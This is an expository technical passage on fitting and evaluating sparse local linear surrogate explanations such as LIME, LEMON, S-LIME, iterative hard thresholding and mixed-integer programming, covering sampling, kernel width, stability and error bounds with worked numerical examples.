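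$$\min_{c,\,w} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z) - g(z))^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(f) - \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z_j)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}.$$

Each feature removes a fixed amount of error, whichever other features are in the support. The best $K$-feature surrogate therefore uses the $K$ features with the highest scores, where a feature's score is $\mathrm{Cov}(f, z_j)^2/\mathrm{Var}(z_j)$. With 100 features and $K = 5$, this replaces 75,287,520 fits with 100 scores and a sort. The penalty form is just as easy to solve, because the best surrogate includes every feature whose score exceeds $\lambda$. The derivation does not require $f$ to be linear or simple.

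For a feature that is present with probability $p_j$, the score equals $p_j(1-p_j)\Delta_j^2$, where $\Delta_j$ is the feature's weight, equal to the average output of $f$ with the feature minus the average without it. Suppose that in the loan model a steady income raises the average output by 0.20 and is present in half of the perturbed applications. Its score is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.010. A missed payment lowers the average output by 0.30 but appears in only 10% of the applications, so its score is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The best one-feature surrogate therefore uses steady income, even though the weight of a missed payment is larger in magnitude.

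Gilbert describes the same situation in geometric terms. If the columns of the matrix are perpendicular and have length one, the best approximation with $K$ columns uses those with the largest inner products with the target. If two columns are nearly parallel, it is hard to tell which to choose.

### Where the derivation fails

Correlation between features brings back the terms that independence removed. Suppose $f$ and three features A, B and C all have variance 1. A and B each have covariance 0.5 with $f$, and their covariance with each other is 0.9. C has covariance 0.4 with $f$ and 0 with A and B. The scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.16, so the rule would select A and B. Because these two carry nearly the same information, they remove only 0.26 of the error, while A and C remove 0.41.

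Proximity weights can make features correlated even if the analyst perturbs each feature separately. Koriche and colleagues use a neighbourhood in which the weight falls exponentially with the number of changed features. This keeps the features independent, and each keeps its value in $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, or about 73% at $\sigma = 1$. If the weight fell exponentially with the square of that number instead, the features would become dependent, because changing one would affect the factor by which changing another reduces the weight.

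A problem may still be tractable when the derivation fails. For example, the requirement $w \cdot x = f(x)$ ties the weights together, so they can no longer be chosen one at a time. Yet if the features are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, minimising the expected squared error under this requirement means finding the permitted point nearest to a known vector. Koriche and colleagues give an exact method for this that takes on the order of $d \log d + k^2$ operations for $d$ features. Proving that a problem is hard requires a reduction, as in Natarajan's proof.

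The derivation fails for trees even when the features are independent, because the value of a split depends on the splits above it. Let $f$ return 1 when exactly one of two particular features is present, and let each of 20 features be present with probability one half. Every feature then has zero covariance with $f$, so the scores don't distinguish the two that matter. A tree that tests those two features has no error, whereas the best linear surrogate is easy to find but useless, because it is a constant. The almost-polynomial tree algorithm by Blanc and colleagues applies to exactly this setting of independent features with equal probabilities.

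In practice the analyst has a finite sample rather than exact expectations, so features that are independent in principle will show small correlations, typically of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ queries. Finding the support with the lowest error on that sample is then an ordinary sparse regression problem, with no general guarantee. The analyst can avoid this by choosing inputs whose features are exactly uncorrelated. For up to 127 features, 128 queries are enough, and the scores then give the best support for that sample, although so few inputs may represent $f$ badly.

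The analyst can also use the queries to estimate the scores directly, without seeking the sample optimum. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true score, the $K$ features with the highest estimates, given their best weights, have an expected error at most $2K\eta$ above the minimum. For four features and $\eta = 0.0005$, the excess error is at most 0.004. Under independent perturbations, the quality of the support therefore depends on how accurately the analyst can estimate the scores from a limited number of queries.

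## Estimating fidelity from queries

Forty on/off features already give about $10^{12}$ possible inputs, so an analyst has to estimate fidelity from a sample. She draws $N$ inputs at random, queries $f$ on each and averages the errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[(f(z) - g(z))^2\bigr] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs near $x$. For a surrogate fixed in advance, this works well however many features there are. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 5,000 queries has a standard error of about 0.004, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

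The estimate becomes less reliable when the analyst uses the same queries to choose the surrogate. Among 75 million possible supports, some will fit the sample well by luck, so the chosen surrogate's error on the sample tends to be lower than its true error. She needs enough queries to estimate the error of every serious candidate accurately.

### LIME's procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues build their sample as follows.

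1. Start with all the readable components of $x$ switched on.
2. Draw a random number of components to keep, with every number equally likely. Choose at random which ones to keep, and switch off the rest. The resulting string of zeros and ones is a mask.
3. Turn the mask back into an input that $f$ can read, such as the text without the missing words or the image with the missing patches greyed out.
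4. Query $f$ on that input and record the output.
5. Weight the sample by its proximity to $x$, using the exponential kernel.
6. After $N$ repetitions, fit a sparse linear model with the masks as features and the recorded outputs as targets.

The running time depends mainly on the number of queries and how long each one takes. In 2016, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with $N = 5{,}000$ queries took under three seconds on a laptop, without parallel processing or a graphics card. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took around ten minutes.

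LIME first draws the number of components to keep, which gives it many samples close to $x$. With forty components, about 12% of the masks keep at least 36 of them. If the analyst tossed a coin for each component instead, fewer than one mask in ten million would keep that many. The drawback is that a mask that keeps one component probably keeps many others, so any two components have a correlation of about one third even before weighting. The shortcut for independent features therefore does not strictly apply to LIME's own samples.

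### Samples unlike real data

Income in a loan application can't be "switched off", so LIME samples tabular data differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the procedure in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, it picks a random bin for each feature, then a random value within that bin. The surrogate's input for a feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate's weight for income is therefore the effect of having an income in the applicant's quartile, not the effect of an extra dollar.

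Because LIME draws the features separately, a sample may combine an age of 20 with 25 years of employment. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output for that sample may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits the surrogate to it. With images, the colour that replaces a missing patch can similarly affect the explanation. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch, and integrated gradients depend on a baseline image because they add up the model's sensitivity along a path from that baseline to the real image.

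*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) lists several methods that generate more realistic samples. MPS-LIME accounts for dependencies between features, and CVAE-LIME generates samples with a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. However, realistic samples have correlated features, so it is harder to decide which of two related features should get the weight.

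Unrealistic samples also make LIME's explanations easy to manipulate. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to hide a classifier's biases by detecting perturbed inputs, as Zhou, Hooker and Wang note in *S-LIME* (2021). A lender could use this to discriminate against real applicants while returning harmless scores to anyone who probes the model with LIME.

### How kernel width can cancel a feature

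If the kernel is very wide, the surrogate has to fit $f$ almost globally. With a very narrow kernel, only samples that share all of the applicant's boxes keep any weight, so every readable feature equals 1 and the surrogate can only be a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg found a less obvious problem at intermediate widths. They studied a linear $f$, for which the right answer is known, and assumed normally distributed data and no complexity penalty.

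With many samples, their formula for the surrogate's weight on feature $j$ amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ inside the applicant's box} - \text{mean outside it}\bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the slope of $f$ and both means include the kernel weights. A narrow kernel centres the weighted samples on the applicant's value, and a wide one centres them on the population mean. If the midpoint of the box lies between the two, some intermediate width centres the samples exactly on the midpoint. The means inside and outside the box are then equal, and the feature gets zero weight however steep the slope. This happens at the width $\nu$ for which

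$$\nu^2 = s^2\,\frac{\xi_j - m_j}{m_j - \mu_j},$$

where $\xi_j$ is the applicant's value, $m_j$ the midpoint of the box, $\mu_j$ the population mean and $s^2$ the variance.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the applicant's value is 0.5, the box runs from 0 to 0.67, and $f$ has a slope of 10. For this same model, the feature's weight is about 1.3 with a width of 1, 0 with a width of 0.70, and about −1.1 with a width of 0.5.

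Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight irrelevant features added. With a width of 1 and 10,000 samples, LIME gave the two relevant features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. It correctly gave the irrelevant features weights near zero. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained. More queries do not correct the weights, because the estimates converge to these values. The surrogate's output at $x$ also generally differs from $f(x)$, even though $f$ is linear.

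The boxes are a large part of the cause. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers the slopes of a linear $f$ in the large-sample limit if it leaves the features undivided and samples from a normal distribution around $x$. The default version keeps the boxes but measures distance between masks instead of between the original inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, showed that when $f$ is linear, this version's weights are proportional to the coefficients of $f$. For models that partition the input space, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that may make the explanation misleading.

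Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing the width. A sensible precaution is to repeat the explanation at several widths and distrust any feature that appears at only some of them.

### Sampling locally

Weighting can also waste most of the queries. Suppose the analyst changes each of forty features with probability 50% and gives a sample with $h$ changed features the weight $e^{-h}$. Her 5,000 queries are then equivalent to about two equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i \pi_i)^2 / \sum_i \pi_i^2$. She can avoid this by leaving each feature unchanged with probability 73%, which samples the same neighbourhood directly, so all 5,000 samples count equally.

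A theorem in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reflects the same problem. For coin-flip masks of $d$ features and a kernel of width $\sigma$, LIME's weights come within $\epsilon$ of their large-sample values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of samples is of order

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta).$$

This many samples is sufficient, but the bound is very loose. With twenty features, $2^{4d}$ alone exceeds $10^{24}$, although there are only about a million different masks. The factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is more informative because it shows how the guarantee weakens as the kernel narrows and fewer samples carry any weight.

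For continuous features, Shrestha and colleagues sample locally with a technique from LEMON, a method Collaris and colleagues published in 2023. The technique draws a random direction, then draws a distance from a distribution that already includes the kernel, and moves that far from $x$ in that direction. Shrestha and colleagues combine this sampling with a piecewise-linear surrogate in their own method, HF-LIME. They tested all three methods on five datasets at six kernel widths. The table gives the root mean squared error for a random forest on the Wine dataset, which has 13 features.

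| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

LIME's default kernel width is $\tfrac34\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too large to be truly local. Across all their tests, LEMON reduced LIME's error by an average of 47% and HF-LIME by 65%. LEMON still fits a linear surrogate, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling. However, the comparison favours the two newer methods, because the test points come from the same distribution as their training samples.

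### From fidelity to relevance

A low fidelity error can also limit the relevance error (the disagreement with $f(x)$ among inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from $x$), even though minimising the relevance error itself is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues proved that

$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w)$$

for every linear explanation $w$ that has at most $k$ non-zero weights and is anchored, meaning that $w \cdot x = f(x)$. Here $R$ is the relevance error and $F$ the fidelity error, both with the squared difference divided by four. Each feature keeps its value in $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's kernel width.

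The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$.

1. Because the explanation is anchored, the surrogate outputs exactly $f(x)$ everywhere on $A$. Its average error on $A$ is therefore the relevance error.
2. The fidelity error averages over all inputs, inside and outside $A$:
$$F(w) = \Pr[A]\,R(w) + \Pr[\text{not } A] \times (\text{average error outside } A).$$
The last term cannot be negative, so $R(w) \le F(w)/\Pr[A]$.
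3. $A$ contains every input that agrees with $x$ on the features in the explanation. There are at most $k$ of these and they vary independently, so $\Pr[A] \ge (1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$.

With $k = 5$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 cuts the factor from roughly 4.8 to 1.9, and raising it to 3 cuts it to 1.3. A factor of 4.8 can be too large, although Koriche and colleagues call it a small constant. In their experiments with $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the best explanations for a credit-approval classifier had an average fidelity error of 0.107 on the sample. If that were the true error, the bound would allow a relevance error of 0.51, so an explanation could fail for about half of the matching applicants, which would make it useless. On the Nomao dataset, an error of 0.224 gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is more useful for regression models, where the errors were often 0.02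 or less.

The inequality works in one direction only, because the relevance error doesn't limit the error outside $A$. If $A$ has probability 0.21, the relevance error is 0.02 and the average error outside $A$ is 0.30, then the fidelity error is 0.21 × 0.02 + 0.79 × 0.30 ≈ 0.24. An analyst who minimises fidelity error would probably reject this explanation, although it holds for 98% of the inputs it describes. The inequality also doesn't apply to LIME's surrogates, because LIME doesn't anchor them.

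### How many queries are enough

Koriche and colleagues also bound the number of queries. Let $\hat F$ be the fidelity error on a sample of $m$ queries drawn from the neighbourhood. If every weight lies between −1 and 1 and

$$m \ge \frac{(k+1)^4}{4\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(16\ln(2d) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigr),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every anchored explanation with at most $k$ features satisfies $R(w) \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k(\hat F(w) + \varepsilon)$. Since this covers all explanations at once, it holds for whichever one the analyst ends up choosing.

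For $k = 5$, $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction in front is $6^4/0.04 = 32{,}400$ and the bracket is 16 × 5.30 + 3.69 ≈ 88.5, so the bound is about 2.9 million queries. Doubling the number of features $d$ adds 13%, while halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the total. The bound does not depend on $\sigma$, because the samples are drawn directly from the neighbourhood and need no weights.

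Even 2.9 million queries give a weak guarantee. At $\sigma = 1$, the factor of 4.8 also multiplies $\varepsilon$, which adds 0.48 to the bound on the relevance error. Reducing this term to 0.05 would take over 260 million queries.

In practice far fewer queries are enough, because the proof covers extremes that rarely occur. Five weights of size 1 could push the surrogate's output to 5 when $f$ never exceeds 1, so the proof has to allow for a loss of up to 9 on a single query. It must also cover every possible combination of weights. Suppose instead that the analyst had one fixed surrogate for each of the 75 million supports, with losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 1,100 queries would be enough to estimate all of their errors to within 0.1, with 95% probability. Koriche and colleagues used 5,000 queries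 in their main comparison and at most 100,000 elsewhere, and reported that the error on the sample reliably predicted the error on fresh inputs.

### When a new seed changes the explanation

When no theorem gives a useful sample size, an analyst can test whether her sample is large enough by rerunning the method with a new random seed and checking whether it selects the same features. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features, then used LIME to explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 samples and five selected features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. In this test, LIME was less robust to sampling noise than Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to be because it weights samples by their proximity to the input.

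Such changes occur when two features are almost equally useful. LIME's selection step adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the part of $f$ that the surrogate does not yet explain. If the two best candidates have estimated correlations $\hat c_1 > \hat c_2$, a new sample may reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept a choice only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}},$$

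where $n$ is the number of samples, $s^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference and $Z_\alpha$ is the threshold for the chosen confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined rerun are noisy. If the test fails, their method, S-LIME, calculates how many samples would have been enough, draws them and starts again. For instance, if the gap at $n = 1{,}000$ is 0.8 of these standard errors and the threshold is 1.645, the new sample size is 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200.

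Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. It equals 1 for identical sets and 0.25 for two sets of five that share two features. For the tumour classifier, the average index for the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME, which had a limit of 10,000 samples. They also tested a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 times). For two patients, LIME scored 0.26 and 0.18, so its runs shared about two features out of five at most. S-LIME scored 1.0 and 0.78, with a limit of 100,000 samples.

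S-LIME needs such a limit because no sample size can separate two features that matter equally. Reporting a tie would be more honest in that case. An alternative is a deterministic version of LIME that replaces random samples with clusters of existing training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that it requires access to those data and works less well if few lie near $x$. The 2026 results for HF-LIME do not show whether local sampling fixes seed instability, because Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the error varied between explained inputs, not between repeated runs on the same input.

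Agreement between seeds is necessary but doesn't show that an explanation is right. If the sample is large, a kernel width that cancels a feature will cancel it in every run. Zhou and colleagues address only sampling noise, and they warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all. They also attribute part of the instability to LASSO, the regression technique LIME uses to select features, because its penalty makes it more likely to select spurious ones.

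## Fitting a sparse linear surrogate

Suppose the analyst has finished querying $f$ on $N$ sampled inputs, each described by $p$ readable features. She now wants the linear surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero weights that has the smallest mean squared error on the outputs of $f$.

Once the $K$ features are chosen, ordinary least squares gives their weights. Choosing the best $K$ features is NP-hard in general, as Natarajan proved. K-LASSO, forward selection and iterative hard thresholding are fast ways to choose them. Mixed-integer programming is slower but can prove that its choice is optimal.

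An example with three features is small enough to work through by hand. A lender's model depends on income, $x_1$, and savings, $x_2$, which are uncorrelated and which the analyst has rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f = 1.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2.$$

The file also contains the applicant's credit limit at another bank, $x_3$. That bank sets the limit partly from income and savings, so $x_3 = 0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent and has variance 0.28. This gives $x_3$ a variance of 1 as well. The lender's model ignores $x_3$ completely. With $K = 2$, the best surrogate uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and has no error. But the covariances of the three features with $f$ are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, so the irrelevant feature has the highest one. (The sample is large enough here for its covariances to match the true ones.)

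This problem arises when an analyst samples realistic applicants to avoid querying $f$ on impossible ones. Perturbing each feature independently prevents this because it breaks the link between $x_3$ and the other two features.

### K-LASSO

The lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of counting the non-zero ones:

$$\min_{w} \; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - w \cdot x)^2\bigr] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

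This objective is convex, so a standard algorithm can find its minimum quickly and reliably. It also sets many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues use it in LIME to choose the features, and then discard its weights. Their K-LASSO procedure works like this:

1. Start with a penalty $\lambda$ so high that every weight is zero.
2. Lower $\lambda$ gradually. A feature enters the surrogate when its covariance with the residual (the part of $f$ that the surrogate does not yet explain) reaches $\lambda$ in absolute value.
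3. Stop when $K$ features have non-zero weights.
4. Remove the penalty and refit the weights of those $K$ features by least squares.

The refit is necessary because the penalty shrinks the weights, sometimes severely.

In the example, $x_3$ enters at $\lambda = 1.2$. As $\lambda$ falls further, the weight of $x_3$ is $1.2 - \lambda$, and the covariance of $x_1$ with the residual is

$$1.1 - 0.6\,(1.2 - \lambda) = 0.38 + 0.6\lambda.$$

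This equals $\lambda$ at 0.95, so $x_1$ enters there. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $0.18 + 0.6\lambda$, which is still below $\lambda$ at 0.95. K-LASSO now has its two features, and the refit gives $g = 0.59x_1 + 0.84x_3$. This surrogate leaves 17.5% of the variance unexplained (0.354 of 2.02), whereas the pair $x_1, x_2$ leaves none. The K-LASSO surrogate also assigns the largest weight to the credit limit, which would be a false reason to give a refused applicant.

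The correct pair never appears on its own further along the path, because $x_2$ enters at $\lambda = 0.63$ but $x_3$ keeps a non-zero weight until $\lambda$ reaches zero. The penalty on the size of the weights favors $x_3$, since one unit of weight on $x_3$ contributes 0.6 of $x_1$ and 0.6 of $x_2$, a total of 1.2, while one unit on $x_1$ or $x_2$ contributes only 1.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, K-LASSO correctly selects the $K$ features with the largest covariances with $f$. If their variances differ, it can select the wrong ones. Suppose one feature is present in half the inputs and shifts the average output by 0.20, while another is present in 10% of them and shifts it by 0.40. Their covariances with $f$ are 0.050 and 0.036, so the common feature enters first, even though the rarer one removes more error (0.0144 against 0.0100). Rescaling all features to equal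 variance before running the lasso corrects the order.

Correlation alone does not always cause a failure either. If every pair of features has the same correlation, as in LIME's text masks before weighting, an irrelevant feature can't overtake two features that both raise $f$. The credit limit overtakes the two relevant features because it is correlated with both of them, while they are uncorrelated with each other.

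### Forward selection

Forward selection starts with no features. At each step, it tries adding each remaining feature in turn, refits the weights by least squares, and keeps the feature that reduces the error most. It stops after $K$ steps. For 100 features and $K = 5$, that takes 490 fits instead of 75 million. It refits without a penalty, so the size of the weights doesn't affect which features it keeps.

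Forward selection still fails on the example. On their own, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ explain 1.21, 0.81 and 1.44 of the variance, so it selects $x_3$ first. Of the remaining 0.58, adding $x_1$ explains 0.226 and adding $x_2$ explains 0.051, so it selects $x_1$ next. Because it cannot remove $x_3$ once selected, it ends with the same pair as K-LASSO and leaves the same 17.5% of the variance unexplained.

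Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, proved a guarantee for forward selection that depends on how far features help each other. Let $h(S)$ be the variance that the best surrogate with support $S$ explains. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} \bigl[h(L \cup \{j\}) - h(L)\bigr]}{h(L \cup S) - h(L)},$$

where $L$ is any subset of the features that forward selection ends up with and $S$ is any set of up to $K$ others that adds something to $L$. The numerator adds up what the features in $S$ would contribute one at a time, and the denominator is what they contribute together. A low ratio means that some features are much more useful as a group than they look individually.

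The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Let $S^*$ be the best support. By the definition of $\gamma$, the separate gains from its features add up to at least $\gamma\,[h(S^*) - h(L)]$.
2. There are at most $K$ of these features, so at least one gains $\gamma/K$ times the current shortfall, $h(S^*) - h(L)$. Forward selection takes the feature with the largest gain, so it does at least as well.
3. Each step therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most $1 - \gamma/K$. After $K$ steps at most $(1-\gamma/K)^K \le e^{-\gamma}$ of it remains, so forward selection explains at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the variance that the best support explains.

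In the example, the ratio is lowest after $x_3$ has entered. Separately, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would add 0.226 and 0.051, a total of 0.276, but together they would add 0.58. The ratio is therefore 0.48, which guarantees that forward selection reaches at least 38% of the best explained variance, and it reaches 82.5%.

This guarantee on explained variance can permit a large error. If the best surrogate explains 95% of the variance and $\gamma = 1$, forward selection might explain as little as 60%, leaving 40% unexplained, which is eight times the smallest possible error of 5%. A guarantee on the error itself is unlikely, because approximating the smallest error within any factor is NP-hard.

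Finding $\gamma$ also means searching over many sets. The smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix is easier to compute and never larger than $\gamma$, so it can replace $\gamma$ in the guarantee. In the example it is 0.15, which guarantees only 14%. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the submodularity ratio predicted the performance of greedy methods much better than earlier measures based on eigenvalues. They think this partly explains why greedy methods often work well even when features are strongly correlated.

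### Iterative hard thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) adjusts all the weights at once and then enforces the budget. Each iteration has two parts:

1. Take a gradient step, which moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
2. Keep the $K$ weights with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero.

Unlike forward selection, IHT can drop a feature that it used earlier. Each iteration also takes little compute and consists mainly of matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors (GPUs).

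In the example, with all weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.54, the first gradient step gives weights of 0.59, 0.49 and 0.65. IHT sets the second weight to zero, which leaves $x_1$ and $x_3$, and later iterations converge to the surrogate that K-LASSO found. At that surrogate, another gradient step would give $x_2$ a weight of 0.21, too small to replace $x_1$ at 0.59. If IHT instead starts from $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their correct weights, it keeps that solution. The result can therefore depend on the starting point, so the analyst can run IHT from several starting points and keep the best result.

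Koriche and colleagues adapted IHT to anchored explanations, which satisfy $w \cdot x = f(x)$. Their version starts with the whole prediction on the intercept. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest weights that satisfy both the budget and the anchoring condition, so every iteration ends with a valid explanation.

Their convergence proof requires the error to curve almost equally in all the sparse directions the algorithm might take. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ of the largest curvature to the smallest must stay below 16/9. Independent perturbations satisfy this with enough queries, but the correlated example, with a ratio of about 12, does not. When the condition holds with the constants in their analysis, each iteration reduces the distance to the best explanation to about a third of its previous value, until the distance reaches a limit that depends on how badly that explanation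 fits.

The guarantee is explicit but very loose. Apart from sampling error, it bounds the fidelity error of IHT's explanation by $1 + 81k\cosh^2(\sigma/2)$ times the smallest possible error, which is about 516 times for $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. On the scale Koriche and colleagues use, the intercept-only explanation already has an error of at most 1, so for these values the bound is informative only if the smallest possible error is below about 0.002. But if an anchored surrogate with $k$ features fits $f$ perfectly, the bound implies that IHT also finds a perfect fit, up to the chosen tolerance. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that the factor covers worst cases that rarely occur, and their experiments support this.

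### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solves the problem exactly by giving each feature an on/off variable $u_j$:

$$-M u_j \le w_j \le M u_j, \qquad \sum_j u_j \le K, \qquad u_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The weight has to be zero if $u_j = 0$ and can take any value between $-M$ and $M$ if $u_j = 1$. $M$ has to be large enough for this range to include the best weights. In the example, $M = 1$ would exclude the perfect surrogate, because its weight on $x_1$ is 1.1.

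A solver searches the on/off choices by branch and bound. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, describe the usual steps:

1. **Branch.** Pick a feature and split the problem in two, one part with the feature on and the other with it off. Each part is a node in a growing tree.
2. **Bound from below.** At each node, solve an easier version of the problem in which the remaining $u_j$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Every valid surrogate at the node is also a solution of the easier version, so none can have a lower error.
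3. **Bound from above.** Use a fast heuristic to find a valid surrogate. The best one so far is called the incumbent.
4. **Prune.** Discard any node whose lower bound is no better than the incumbent.
5. **Stop** when no nodes remain or when the gap between the incumbent and the lowest remaining bound is small enough.

Pruning can save a lot of work. Suppose the incumbent for the forty-feature loan model has an error of 0.10, and excluding steady income gives a lower bound of 0.12 on the error. No surrogate without steady income can then beat the incumbent, so the solver discards 82,251 of the 91,390 possible supports in one step.

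The bounds also provide the certificate. If the solver stops with an incumbent at 0.10 and a lower bound of 0.09, the analyst knows that no surrogate in the family can improve on hers by more than 0.01 on this sample. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) emphasised this advantage when they revived exact sparse regression in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*. They used a fast first-order method to give the solver a strong incumbent from the start. Their approach also accepts extra constraints on the weights, so requirements such as anchoring are easy to add.

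The lower bound comes from a problem similar to the lasso. When $u_j$ can be fractional, its smallest allowed value is $|w_j|/M$, so the budget $\sum_j u_j \le K$ becomes $\sum_j |w_j| \le KM$, which limits the sum of the absolute weights as the lasso does. MIP uses this problem to bound how good a surrogate could be, while K-LASSO uses the lasso to choose the features.

This bound is often weak, so newer solvers add a ridge penalty $\lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$ to the objective and replace each $w_j^2$ with $w_j^2/u_j$. A weight of 0.5 with its switch at 0.5 then contributes 0.5 to the sum instead of 0.25. The replacement doesn't change the objective for a valid surrogate, because its switches are all 0 or 1, but it raises the objective for fractional solutions and so raises the lower bound. However, the certificate applies to the objective with the ridge penalty, which slightly shrinks the weights.

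On the three-feature example, the solver might branch on $x_3$ first. With $x_3$ off, the two remaining features fit the budget and leave no error. The error cannot be negative, so the solver can stop there with proof that it has found the best pair.

### Tests on real models

Koriche and colleagues compared MIP and IHT with LIME and with MAPLE, an older method that also fits a local linear surrogate. MAPLE weights each sample by how often the trees of a random forest put it in the same leaf as $x$. It has no budget, so it can use every feature.

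They used 16 public datasets, eight for classification and eight for regression, on subjects ranging from credit approval to cancer drugs. They converted the attributes into yes-or-no features, between 12 and 1,652 per dataset, and trained a neural network on each dataset. For each network, they explained ten predictions with $k = 5$, 5,000 queries and $\sigma = 1$. All methods received the same sample, so differences in the results came from the fitting. MIP ran on Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of 120 seconds per explanation.

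The table shows average errors on fresh inputs for six of the datasets. MAPLE is absent because it did not keep to five features.

| Dataset | Features | Fidelity error: IHT | MIP | LIME | Relevance error: IHT | MIP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
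| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.228 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

IHT did almost as well as the exact MIP solver. On the sample itself, their average fidelity errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets, and IHT was at most 6% worse on the others. LIME had a higher relevance error than MIP on 15 datasets and tied on the remaining one, where every method was nearly perfect. The median ratio of LIME's relevance error to MIP's was 1.3, but on Credit Approval the ratio was 6.

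The relevance errors are also far below the theoretical bound. For Credit Approval, MIP's relevance error was 0.007, while the bound was about 0.51. Across all datasets, the average relevance error of MIP and IHT was at most 1.95 times their fidelity error, while the bound allows up to 4.8 times.

MAPLE's explanations used a single coefficient on one dataset and an average of 598 on another, and they failed to match the model's prediction at $x$ in 84% of the 160 tasks. Its fidelity error on Credit Approval was 0.284, far worse than that of the five-feature surrogates. On the largest dataset, its error on the sample was lower than MIP's (0.008 against 0.018), but with hundreds of coefficients, its explanations were hardly readable.

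MIP proved optimality for all 100 explanations on datasets with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 on datasets with 149 or more. For the other 58, it ran out of time and returned the best surrogate it had found. On the Musk dataset, the surrogates it returned had an average objective value of 0.124, and a relaxed version of the problem gave an average lower bound of 0.077, so the best possible surrogates could have been anywhere from no better to 38% better on average.

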